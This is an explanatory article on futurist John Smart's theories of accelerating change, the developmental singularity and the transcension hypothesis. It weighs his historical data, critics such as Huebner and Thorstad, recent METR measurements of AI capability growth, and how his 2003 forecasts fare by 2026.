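# John Smart on accelerating change, the developmental singularity and machine intelligence

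## Who John Smart is and what he set out to study

John M. Smart is an American futurist and systems theorist who studies accelerating change, by which he means that the most complex systems of each age, today technologies, have changed faster and faster over cosmic and human history. Since 1999 he has argued that this acceleration is natural and partly predictable, and that it probably follows a similar course wherever intelligent life arises. He argues that it leads first to machine intelligence and later to extremely dense computation. He has worked mostly through small nonprofits he founded or co-founded, and has also written a few long papers.

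A biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, *Professor John M. Smart*, lists a first degree in business administration, a master's in futures studies and two years of medical school. According to AbeBooks' *John Smart*, he learned systems thinking during his medical studies from James Grier Miller. Miller was a pioneer of living systems theory, which describes cells, organisms and societies with one set of concepts. Smart's own theory takes a similar approach to the universe, treating its history as if it were, in part, the growth of an organism.

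### Vinge's singularity

Smart's first project in the field took its name from an idea of the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In "The Coming Technological Singularity", an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would make greater-than-human intelligence possible within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might happen: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network and its users could do so together, a person and a machine could become so closely linked that they counted as one superhuman mind, or biologists could improve the human brain.

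Vinge's argument for a sharp break starts with the speed of problem-solving. Animals adapt to most problems no faster than natural selection. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such trials faster still would open a comparable gap between itself and us. It could also design its own successor, a point Vinge took from the statistician I. J. Good, and that successor could do the same in less time, leading to runaway progress. Vinge called this a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their careful extrapolations kept ending in something they could not describe. He had only analogies for what lay beyond, some of them grim, and he named human extinction as one possibility.

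Vinge thought nobody could foresee what would follow the singularity, but he did forecast its arrival from the steady improvement of computer hardware. He held that if the singularity could happen, it would, because any country that banned the work would leave the advantage to someone else. He also outlined the alternative, in which hardware progress levels off and nothing ever "wakes up".

### Smart's version

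In 1999 Smart started SingularityWatch.com, which Edge's *John Smart* describes as the first website devoted to a fully multidisciplinary study of accelerating change. By May 2003, when he lectured to about thirty people in a Stanford dormitory, he was forecasting well past the point where Vinge thought prediction became impossible. Peter Y. Chou (2003) published detailed notes of the lecture in *Understanding the Singularity*. Smart distinguished six meanings of "singularity", including the infinities of mathematics and the black holes of cosmology. His theory depends on two of the six. The technological singularity, Vinge's event, is the arrival of self-aware machine intelligence, which Smart placed around 2060. He treated it as a stage on the way to the developmental singularity, the end state of the whole accelerating process, in which intelligence turns towards ever smaller and denser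 "inner space".

A year later Smart's organisation, by then called the Acceleration Studies Foundation, explained the idea in *What is the "Technological Singularity"?* (2004). It credits Vinge but recasts his event as a phase change, after which new properties appear and new laws apply. On this account, the emergence of human consciousness was an earlier phase change, and animals could not have understood the culture and ethics that followed. The foundation put the next one 20 to 140 years away, depending on the expert.

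The foundation also conceded that nobody can fully understand the laws of a new phase from inside the old one, which is close to what Vinge had said, so the two men differ in degree. Vinge thought that nearly everything after the transition was impossible to foresee. Smart thinks the details are impossible to foresee but the general direction is not, because the trend that led up to the transition continues after it. That is a large assumption. If new laws take over at the transition, a trend observed under the old laws is weaker evidence about what comes next, and Smart needs an independent reason to think that this particular trend survives. His reason is the distinction between evolution and development, explained below. In the 2003 lecture he said that the future as a whole cannot be predicted, but "special subsets are extremely predictable".

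### The institute and the Stanford conferences

Published accounts give two founding dates for Smart's main organisation. Chou dates the Institute for Accelerating Change to 2002, while the Acceleration Studies Foundation says it was founded in 2003. The older name was still in use that summer, when KurzweilAI, in *Accelerating-change conference announced* (2003), named the institute as producer of a September conference at Stanford. The foundation later counted that conference as its first, and it signed the material for the second in 2004. Most likely, the institute founded in 2002 became the foundation, which dates its own founding to 2003.

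Smart explained the organisation's purpose in the press release for its first conference (Nanotechnology Now, 2003), saying that "accelerating change is a fact" and that too few people understood how large a fact it was. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change* lists three conferences, all held at Stanford. The first, "Exploring the Future of Accelerating Change" (12–14 September 2003), was about acceleration as a universal process. The second, "Physical Space, Virtual Space, and Interface" (5–7 November 2004), covered virtual worlds and their overlap with the physical world. The third was "Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Amplification" (16–18 September 2005), where intelligence amplification means technology that makes people more capable instead of making machines more autonomous. The series has been on hiatus since.

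The speakers came from business and popular science as much as from universities. *The World's First Singularity Conference* (2003), an announcement of the event, announced twenty-four speakers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, the journalist Robert Wright and John Koza. Koza ran a company working on genetic programming, a way of breeding software by variation and selection. Smart's institute also invited skeptics. Kurzweil opened by defending his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps to produce the next. A press release by Tyler Emerson, *Technological Acceleration* (2003), billed this as a debate with the biologist Michael Denton and the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi.

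Vinge opened the 2005 conference. Jon Udell (2005) reported in *Accelerating Change 2005* that Vinge now distinguished a "soft take-off", gradual enough for people to adjust, from a "hard" one. In his slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge allowed that a soft take-off might last years and leave people arguing over when it began and ended. This brought him a little closer to Smart's view of the singularity as a stage in a longer process.

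### The 2006 Singularity Summit

On 13 May 2006 Smart spoke at the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted it, and the co-sponsors included the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The summit drew a far larger crowd than his dormitory lecture. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a report of more than 1,800 filled seats and 1,000 people on the waiting list.

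MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the titles of the talks. The press release, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) posted as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, gave the question that each of nine speakers would address. Smart was on the list of speakers but was not one of those nine.

| Speaker | Title of the talk | Question announced beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff? | Will the change be gradual or rapid, and how will humans stay in control? |
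| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Artificial Intelligence and existential risks | Will superintelligence reduce existential risks, such as the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism? |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Singularity Institute | The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion | How can we shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity? |
| John Smart | Searching for the Big Picture: Systems Theories of Accelerating Change | None |

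Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all started from the coming of superintelligence and asked how fast it would arrive, how it would affect other dangers, and how people might steer it. Smart's title points to the earlier question of what kind of process would produce superintelligence. Drexler came closest to him by asking whether nanotechnology would create a feedback loop that drives acceleration, but he was concerned with a single technology. Smart's search for a general theory of acceleration fit a little awkwardly with the printed programme, which, as quoted in the blog post *Is the singularity near?* (2006), defined the singularity as a hypothesised "event horizon" beyond which models of the future stop giving reliable answers.

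The most useful written guide to Smart's argument is another blog post, *Evolutionary Development* (2006), which links to his audio and slides and describes the talk as one on "MEST compression", Smart's name for the tendency of leading systems to get more done with less matter, energy, space and time. (He later reordered the letters to STEM.) The post outlines the argument roughly as follows. Living things and information technology both move towards more efficient designs. Humans dominate the planet because their bodies and brains are efficient in this sense and suited to building intelligent machines, so human-level AI is the natural next step. An AI able to modify itself would keep redesigning its hardware for greater efficiency, which would lead it into small and virtual spaces rather than out into the galaxy. The post also includes Smart's views on alien civilisations and doesn't mark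 which parts he gave on stage, so it is safer to use as an outline of his position in 2006 than as a record of the talk.

Reactions to the day varied. Dick Lepre, who wrote a blog on macroeconomics, reported on Daily Kos that Smart was the one speaker who seemed to have a comprehensive idea of what it was all about, good and bad. *Is the singularity near?* singled out Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, did not mention Smart, and complained that there was little science in the ideas so far. Both can be right, because a theory can be the most comprehensive available and still lack tests.

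At the following year's Summit, Yudkowsky sorted thinking about the singularity into three schools. He put Smart and Kurzweil in the school of accelerating change, which holds that technological change feeds on itself. The strong form of this view adds that the change follows curves smooth enough to forecast from. He put Vinge in a different school, named after the event horizon.

### Evolution and development

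In biology, evolution is the change of populations over generations, and development is the growth of a single organism from egg to adult. Smart applies both terms to any complex system. In *Evo Devo Universe?*, Smart (2009) calls a process evolutionary when it is random, creative and divergent, and developmental when it is conservative, convergent and statistically predictable.

His standard example, which he was already using in the 2003 lecture, is a pair of identical twins. Because they start from the same genes, they grow the same body plan, get their adult teeth at about the same age, and go through puberty and ageing in the same order, but their thumbprints differ. Someone who has watched other children grow up can predict roughly when the teeth will come in, but nobody can predict the thumbprint from the genes. Smart would call the teeth an example of development and the thumbprint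 an example of evolution, with both processes occurring in the same body.

Georgiev, Smart and colleagues (2019) extend this idea to whole universes in *Evolution, Development and Complexity*. They suggest that two universes with identical physical parameters would, like the twins, differ unpredictably in detail but share a broad set of milestones. Smart counts machine intelligence among these milestones, so he can hold that its arrival was never much in doubt, even though no one can foresee which company or country will build it or what form it will take.

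Biologists count it as part of evolution when separate lineages arrive at the same solution, as many have with eyes, but Smart classes this convergence as development. The word "development" can also mislead by suggesting a built-in programme. An embryo has one, inherited from a long line of ancestors, but whether the universe has anything similar is an open question, and the 2019 volume treats it as one. In 2009 Smart wrote "evo devo" without its hyphen to separate his "speculative philosophy and systems theory" from evo-devo biology, the established science that studies how development and evolution shape each other.

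It is harder to tell the two kinds of process apart when nobody knows the answer beforehand. Evo Devo Universe, the research community that Smart helped to found, names three ways to recognise development: watching a system through its whole life cycle, comparing ecosystems that evolved separately, and simulating the causes, as the biologist Eric Davidson did for the gene networks of sea urchin embryos. All three work well for embryos or species, which come in large numbers. Human technology has only one history on one planet, so there is nothing to compare it with. Smart knew the problem was unsolved, and one of his closing questions in the 2003 lecture was what methods would distinguish evolutionary randomness from a developmental trajectory.

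### Evo Devo Universe and the teaching of foresight

Smart and the philosopher Clément Vidal founded Evo Devo Universe in 2008 to pursue such questions with other scholars. According to Georgiev and colleagues, 35 people from fields ranging from cosmology to the social sciences attended the first conference, at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Vidal selected twelve papers by peer review for a volume and organised open commentaries on them. The 2019 book contains nineteen papers and grew out of a second meeting, in Cancún in 2017. Its editors acknowledge that most scientists who study complex systems stress unpredictability and contingency, which makes the group's interest in convergence a minority position. The community remains small, with roughly 120 scholars on its mailing list. According to the Acceleration Studies Foundation, the community renamed itself the Evo-Devo Institute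 in 2024, and the foundation is now its research subsidiary.

Smart published his main papers on the long-run future in 2002, 2009 and 2012, and over the same period turned increasingly to teaching foresight, or systematic thinking about possible futures. He taught in a master's programme on emerging technologies at the University of Advancing Technology in Arizona and, according to Nikola Danaylov's *John Smart* (2022), has lectured at the Naval Postgraduate School since 2012. His teaching company, Foresight University, was founded in 2015 according to the foundation, or in 2016 according to Danaylov. Its courses apply his theory by having students sort futures into probable, possible, preferred and preventable ones. Probable futures correspond to what Smart calls development, and possible futures to what he calls evolution.

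Smart draws on several kinds of evidence for his larger theory: records of when past changes occurred, analogies with biology, arguments from physics, astronomical observations that could count for or against it, and the history of human cooperation. The foundation writes that science "has yet to validate" the processes it thinks drive acceleration.

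## What historical trends show about accelerating change

Smart's historical evidence consists mainly of two series that he showed in his 2003 lecture at Stanford. The first is a list of ages that grow shorter towards the present, which he uses to estimate when the technological singularity will come. The second, which he borrowed from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, ranks things from galaxies to computer chips by the energy that flows through each gram. Smart uses it to argue that the acceleration is a physical process.

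### The developmental spiral

Smart calls his list of ages the "developmental spiral". In Chou's notes it begins with a Hominid Age two million years ago and runs through tribal, agricultural and imperial ages to the Scientific Age. The ages from then on have dates:

| Age | Dates | Length in years | Length relative to the previous age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 1390–1770 | 380 | about 0.43 |
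| Industrial | 1770–1950 | 180 | 0.47 |
| Information | 1950–2020 | 70 | 0.39 |
| Symbiotic | 2020–2050 | 30 | 0.43 |
| Autonomy | 2050–2060 | 10 | 0.33 |

If each age after 2020 lasted 0.4 times as long as the one before, the lengths of infinitely many ages would add up to 70 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.4), or about 47 years. The series would end around 2067, not far from Smart's date of 2060. However, a ratio of one third gives 2055, and one half gives 2090. *Entering a dark age of innovation*, a New Scientist article (Adler, 2005), gives Smart's own range as 2040 to 2080.

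The ratio depends on where Smart divides history into ages. An error in Chou's notes shows how much this matters. They list the Scientific Age as 380 years long but date it 1500–1770, which is 270 years. (Smart's finer divisions start in 1390, which fits the 380.) If the Scientific Age started in 1500, the Industrial Age would be two thirds as long, and a constant ratio of two thirds would delay the end until 2160. The older ages don't follow a constant ratio. The second age on the list is about 0.04 times as long as the first, while the age just before the Scientific Age is about 0.6 times as long as the one before it.

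Smart also divided the years since 1390 into shorter cycles, including three scientific and three industrial revolutions. The first cycle lasts 110 years, and each one after it is ten years shorter, down to 10 years. Because the cycles shrink by a fixed amount, the series must end in 2050, whatever happened in the years it covers. Smart then added one more decade, filled it with cycles of five, two and one years, and called this part of the scheme a "caricature".

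Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart has a similar feature. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* points out that the chart follows a hyperbolic curve, although he calls the pattern exponential. Unlike an exponential curve, which keeps rising but never becomes infinite, a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, which is 2029 in Kurzweil's chart. Similarly, if each age is shorter than the last by a constant ratio, infinitely many ages fit before a fixed date. No real process can do this, so the pattern must break down by that date, and we need other evidence to say what happens instead.

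Smart had a better example of a predictable trend. In 1977 the chemist Richard Dickerson fitted a formula to the number of protein structures that scientists had solved, which had grown from one in 1961 to 23. The formula predicted 12,066 structures for late March 2001, when the Protein Data Bank held 12,123. The example is better because people can count protein structures, while the spiral has no comparable unit, since historians can disagree about what counts as an age.

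### Energy rate density

Chaisson's measure does have a unit. Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, defines energy rate density as the amount of energy passing through a system per unit of time and per unit of mass. Total energy won't do as a measure of complexity, he argues, because a star has far more of it than a flower. He also rejects the number of genes, since humans have about 22,300 and apples about 57,000. These are the values Smart showed in 2003:

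| System | Energy rate density (erg per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.5 |
| Stars | 2 |
| Early planets | 75 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Animals | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Human culture | 500,000 |
| Internal combustion engines | 1 million |
| Jet engines | 100 million |
| Pentium chips | 100 billion |

The figure for the brain is easy to check. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 200 million erg per second, and weighs about 1,400 grams, which gives roughly 143,000 erg per second per gram.

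As a measure of complexity, though, the series rates a jet engine as several hundred times more complex than a human brain. Chaisson accepts this ranking. In his chapter of *Cosmos and Culture*, a NASA volume edited by Dick and Lupisella (2009), he calls human brains the most complex clump of *animate* matter known and treats machines as products of a later phase, cultural evolution. His evidence there compares engines with other engines, which became more intricate as their energy flows rose, from the Wright brothers' engine to that of the F-117 jet. He adds that complex systems depend on an optimum flow of energy, since too little starves a system and too much destroys it.

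This is a reasonable defence of comparisons within one family of machines, but a weaker defence of a single scale that runs from stars to chips. A jet engine uses energy quickly because it is built to produce thrust, so its rate of energy use is a poor measure of how intricate it is.

The values also depend on how much matter one counts. A chip that draws 50 watts reaches a hundred billion erg per second per gram, or 10,000 watts per gram, only if one counts about five thousandths of a gram of material. The brain's value is based on the whole organ. A desktop computer that draws 200 watts and weighs ten kilograms has a value of 200,000 erg per second per gram, close to the brain's.

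Chaisson draws a different lesson from his series than Smart does. He writes that complex systems evolve "unceasingly, uncaringly, and unpredictably", along an aimless path that happened to lead to humans, and he doubts that the universe works like a machine following a fixed program. Smart's argument requires the rise to be developmental, meaning that it would happen again in much the same way elsewhere. Chaisson's numbers can't be used to test which view is right, because both men expect the same upward curve.

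### STEM compression

Smart sees these figures as examples of STEM compression, the trend towards doing more with less. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books* includes increasing density as well as efficiency in its definition. In the lecture, Smart traced the trend through eight levels, or substrates, from galaxies and stars through cells, brains and language to computers and eventually conscious AI. Each new level processes information in less space and time than the one before, and Smart thinks the trend ends only at the density of a black hole.

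The rise in Chaisson's energy flow is compatible with Smart's claim that leading systems use less energy, because energy per second per gram is the energy used for each computation multiplied by the number of computations per second per gram. If each computation takes a tenth of the energy but each gram performs a thousand times as many per second, the energy flow per gram rises a hundredfold.

Chaisson's series measures only the product, which would also rise if computation became more wasteful. Engineers can measure the two factors separately in computers, where efficiency has improved enormously, but there is no agreed way to count computations in galaxies or plants. STEM compression is therefore a well-supported trend in computing that Smart extends to the rest of history by analogy.

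### Why Smart thinks computation keeps going

Most growth curves flatten. Bacteria in a dish double until they run out of food or meet competitors, and Smart told his Stanford audience that populations, ideas and individual technologies level off for the same two reasons. He made an exception for computation because each generation needs less space, time, energy and matter for the same work, and because nothing else at its level is fast enough to compete with it. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. Smart's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, which he traced back 110 years through five successive technologies.

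Chaisson's measure, energy rate density, shows a similar succession. According to *An Economy Viewed as a Far-from-Equilibrium System*, it rises sharply for a given kind of system and then tapers off, until evolution or culture produces a new kind. But this pattern continues only if a successor always emerges, and five successful transitions in computing don't guarantee a sixth.

Smart also cited the physicist Rolf Landauer for the idea that computation has no minimum level. But Landauer is best known for the minimum energy that a computer must use to erase one bit, although in theory a machine that never erases anything can avoid this limit. Smart left some room for doubt by asking, in one of his closing questions, what people should measure to find out whether computation is on an S-curve, which flattens, or a J-curve, which doesn't.

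### Huebner's count of innovations

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the Naval Air Warfare Center in California, published evidence that innovation had been slowing for more than a century. He took 7,200 important innovations from a recent history of science and technology, divided them by world population, and found that the rate peaked in 1873. US patents divided by US population peaked in 1915. Huebner compared technology to a tree whose trunk and main branches people had mostly discovered already. He had an economic limit in mind, and Huebner (2005) gives the example of a canal across the United States, which engineers could dig but nobody could afford. He estimated that humanity had already made 85 per cent of economically feasible technologies.

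Smart first attacked Huebner's patent data, which ended with an average for the 1990s. According to Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, the data showed that patents per person in 1999 were at 75 per cent of their peak. Smart checked patent office and census tables and found that the rate had since climbed to 95 per cent. That undermines the claim of a steady decline, but it isn't evidence of acceleration, because the rate was still slightly below its level ninety years earlier. Patents are also a poor measure over such a long period, because patent law changes.

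The list of innovations is harder to dismiss. Kurzweil called it arbitrary, but the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that a later researcher, Woodley, compared Huebner's numbers with three independent indices and found good agreement. The correlation with the index in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* was 0.865. However, people who chronicle technology may share the same blind spots, which could explain some of the agreement.

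Adler reports that Smart accepted Huebner's findings but thought innovation was passing from people to machines, where it happens "under the hood". A modern car, for instance, involves a great deal of automated design and supply-chain computation that no historian lists as an invention. Smart suggested another cause in his written review, which stbalbach (2005) posted for discussion on the website MetaFilter in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*. As technology satisfies people's needs, they may lose interest in more of it and turn to personal growth. Huebner answered that it makes no difference whether a human or a machine innovates, and that anything chroniclers don't notice is probably minor.

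Huebner had a point, because a theory that predicts acceleration and also predicts that nobody will see it is very hard to test. Drexler suggested testing it by tracking capabilities such as transport speed or the cost of computation, only some of which have grown exponentially. Huebner and Smart were also partly measuring different things. Huebner's rate for 2005, seven innovations per billion people per year, matched that of 1600, but the population was about twelve times as large, so the yearly total was too. Smart's theory is about the most advanced systems, which can speed up while the average per person falls.

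Huebner extrapolated his curve and found that the rate of innovation per person would fall to its medieval level in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with recent progress in AI, although a strict test would need a new list of innovations, compiled the way his was. The physicist Theodore Modis took a middle position. He thought the world was near its peak rate of change and that a long, slow decline would follow.

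### Thorstad's objection and the recent evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That claim is narrower than Smart's theory of history, but both depend on fast growth that lasts. Thorstad argues that such growth is rare enough to require very strong evidence. He cites a 1960 model that described the past well but predicted that world population, now a little over eight billion, would become infinite by 2026.

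His main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find once the easier ones have been found. This applies even to Moore's law, Smart's favourite example. The law held from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold over the same period, so the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. Chips did more with less, as STEM compression requires, but each doubling took more human effort than the last.

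Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Physics is another constraint, because the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and similar tasks. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

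One candidate is now the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that it completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. Individual figures can be very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the growth since 2019 is much too large to be noise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since added tasks that take people far longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue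 on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

These are mostly software tasks whose answers a program can check, so developers can train models on them by trial and error. That is much harder where success is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up on several measures since 2024 but warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to verify. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

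METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence on self-improvement. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

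The finding counts against Thorstad's expectation of an early slowdown, and it supports what Smart told Adler in 2005 about machines taking over the work of innovation. But it covers only about a year, and Thorstad's argument concerns growth over many orders of magnitude, where even mild diminishing returns would add up.

### The 2003 forecasts in 2026

Smart attached detailed forecasts to his ages, and a few of them can now be scored.

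| Period | What Smart forecast in 2003 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2040 | People operate computers through ordinary language | True, from the start of the period |
| 2020–2040 | Commercial evolutionary computing and evolvable hardware | Not the main route to AI so far |
| 2020–2040 | Early "personality capture" by language interfaces | Too vague |
| 2020–2040 | Crusades for peace, justice and equity; materialism slowly unravels | Too vague |
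| 2040–2050 | Significant but limited machine autonomy | Early, by roughly 15 years |
| 2050–2060 | World population peaks | Open |
| About 2060 | AI claims self-awareness | Open, and too vague |

Smart's best forecast was about language. He expected a "linguistic user interface" to replace the graphical one and to make people more capable before machines became autonomous. Chatbots came into wide public use in late 2022, and systems that carry out long tasks on their own followed, so he also had the order right. He was less accurate about the method. In the lecture he stressed evolutionary computation, in which software tries millions of designs and keeps the best, but the systems that succeeded are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. His theory allows for this, since it holds that only the outcome is fixed and that how it comes about is unpredictable.

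Machine autonomy came much sooner than Smart expected. He had placed "significant though still limited autonomy" in the 2040s, but the phrase already fits well a model that completes about half of a set of day-long software tasks without help and designs poor experiments. In an essay on resilience in the age of AI, Smart (2026) cites OpenAI's announcement that a version of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to debug its own training, and concludes that recursive self-improvement has arrived and that humanity has entered a "Symbiocene". The name resembles that of the Symbiotic Age, which he had dated from 2020, but in 2003 he put technology that largely directs and improves itself in the 2050s.

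The early arrival supports Smart's general claim of acceleration but counts against his timetable. If the autonomy he expected in the 2040s is already here, the first part of the Symbiotic Age took about six years instead of twenty, and the ages no longer follow his regular ratio. Vinge, who did not propose such a curve, would have been surprised by a singularity later than 2030, and his date now looks more plausible than 2060.

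Smart's forecast of a population peak can be tested, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has numbers levelling off only around 2100, decades later than he expected. Several of the other forecasts never had a clear test. Almost any period of history would satisfy a forecast of crusades for justice, and it is unclear whether an assistant that remembers its user's preferences has captured a personality. The forecast for 2060 is also hard to test. Smart wrote in 2026 that AI behaviour already includes primitive self-awareness, but he still expected AIs to claim consciousness only "eventually", although a chatbot can already make that claim if a user asks for it.

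## The developmental singularity and the search for alien civilizations

Smart's timetable ends around 2060, but his theory extends well beyond that date. If machine intelligence is a predictable stage of development, it should also have appeared on other planets, many of them much older than Earth. Astronomers have found no sign of it. Smart thinks this is because advanced civilizations move into ever smaller and denser spaces, until nobody outside can see them.

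### The Fermi paradox

The puzzle is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* describes it as the mismatch between high estimates of the chance of alien intelligence and the apparent lack of evidence for any. In *Fermi's Paradox*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009) cites estimates that a civilization could colonize the Galaxy in one million to 100 million years. He also gives a median age of about 6.4 billion years for the Galaxy's Earth-like planets, compared with 4.5 billion for the Earth. A typical one is therefore about 1.9 billion years older than the Earth, which is 19 times the longest colonization estimate.

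The colonists could be machines. A probe could build copies of itself from local material and send them to the next stars, so the number of probes would grow exponentially. Ćirković adds that the paradox would remain even if such probes were impossible, because astronomers also see no giant engineering works around other stars.

### How the idea developed

The idea that older civilizations have turned into something we can't recognize predates Smart. Ćirković traces it to the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1933 imagined these civilizations as a "superreason" with interests beyond our understanding.

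Smart dates his own version to 2000 and set it out in a 2002 paper for a symposium of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. According to a reader's summary on a mailing list, Pri5c0 (2002), in *Practical Cosmology*, the main claim is that soon after a civilization becomes able to contact others or expand outwards, it also becomes able to leave ordinary space-time for somewhere more attractive, and does so. The short interval matters because a civilization that could launch self-copying probes long before it could leave might well launch some.

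Smart gave the idea a larger framework in 2009, in his chapter of Dick and Lupisella's NASA volume. It contains three hypotheses, each a special case of the one before:

- The *informational computational universe*: the universe processes information, and intelligent life may play some part in guiding it.
- The *evo devo universe*: the universe both evolves unpredictably and develops predictably, and STEM compression is part of its development.
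- The *developmental singularity*: intelligence everywhere is bound to produce, "very soon in cosmologic time", a computing system resembling a black hole.

Smart warned that each hypothesis was more speculative and less well grounded than the last. Because the hypotheses are nested, a reader who accepts the third must also accept the first two, but can accept the first two and reject the third.

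By 2010 he was calling the third one the transcension hypothesis. Smart (2021) recalls in *The Goodness of the Universe* that he first presented it academically that year, at a Royal Society conference on extraterrestrial life. The journal *Acta Astronautica* published the full paper, *The transcension hypothesis*, in September 2012.

### The steps of the argument

| Step | Kind of support |
|---|---|
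| A small, stable set of genes directs how an organism develops | Data, with rough percentages |
| The universe also develops, through a life cycle with predictable stages | Analogy |
| Universes reproduce through black holes | Conjecture |
| The most complex systems have occupied ever smaller regions | Data, but it depends on what counts as most complex |
| The trend continues until it reaches the density of a black hole | Conjecture |

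In an online version of *The Transcension Hypothesis*, Smart (2011) starts his argument from genetics, estimating that 2 to 5 per cent of the genes in a complex organism direct its development. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, the figure is 2 to 3 per cent, or roughly 260 to 390 of about 13,000 genes. These developmental genes change very slowly over evolutionary time, while the rest vary much more freely.

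In the 2009 chapter, Smart turned this into a rule of thumb for all complex systems, suggesting that about 95 per cent of what creates and controls them is unpredictable and 5 per cent is predictable. He did not know why the rule should hold. It would explain why predictable trends in society are so hard to find, since random variation would hide them. But anyone who believes in such a trend could also use the rule to justify that belief when most of the evidence looks random.

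Smart next compares the Big Bang to a germinating seed and the expanding universe to an embryo. To explain where the seed came from, he draws on the physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection. Smolin proposed that matter collapsing inside a black hole "bounces" and starts a new universe, whose physical constants differ slightly from those of its parent. Universes that make many black holes leave many offspring, so after enough generations most universes have constants that favour black holes. If the same constants also favour long-lived stars and complex chemistry, the theory explains why our universe seems so well suited to life. According to Smart's chapter, by the mid-1990s Smolin's team had tested about 8 of some 20 constants in simple simulations. The results suggested that our universe is well tuned both for complex life and for producing hundreds of trillions of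 black holes.

Intelligence plays no part in Smolin's theory. Smart considers this a shortcoming and, like the cosmologist Edward Harrison before him, proposes that civilizations help their universe to reproduce. Selection would favour intelligent life, however, only if universes with civilizations left noticeably more or better-adapted offspring than universes without them, and dying stars already make so many black holes that a civilization's contribution might be negligible. Smart doubts that any mind could pass into the next universe, because if it could, we should find traces of our predecessors everywhere. He thinks only small changes to the "seed", the constants, would get through.

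Smart argues that the analogy can be useful even if the universe is not literally alive. He also argues that because replication, variation and development occur at so many scales, the simplest assumption is that the universe works the same way. But he concedes that nobody can yet see galaxies or the whole universe as systems of this kind without first assuming that they replicate somewhere outside our universe. The analogy therefore depends on the assumption that universes replicate and can't serve as evidence for it.

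He takes the slower appearance of new forms in aging systems as another sign that the universe is maturing. Stars had made the elements that life needs long before Earth formed, and no new animal body plans have appeared since the early Cambrian, about 550 million years ago. He also cites a fall in the rate at which families of marine animals originate. But this rate is the number of new families divided by the number of existing ones, so it would fall as families accumulated even if new ones kept appearing at a steady pace.

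Transcension may not require the universe to have a life cycle. Smart gives the streamlined fin as an example of convergence, and expects it to evolve on any Earth-like planet because water resists movement in the same way everywhere. Civilizations might similarly converge on dense computing because of its physical advantages, whether or not our universe came from an earlier one. This version is easier to defend, but it depends entirely on the trend towards smaller spaces and on the advantages of extreme density.

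### The trend towards smaller spaces

Smart argues that more complex systems have occupied progressively smaller regions of space, a trend he calls the increasing "locality" of complexity. It begins with matter spread through the whole universe and continues through galaxies to the habitable zones around certain stars. On Earth, bacteria live miles down in the crust and miles up in the air, while more complex cells live closer to the surface. Human civilizations occupy less space than these cells, and industrial cities occupy even less. Intelligent machines would at first fill only a small part of the cities.

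In the 2011 text, Smart roughly defines complexity as the number of unique combinations of structure and function in a system. Nobody has counted these for a galaxy or a city, so ranking systems by complexity depends on judgement.

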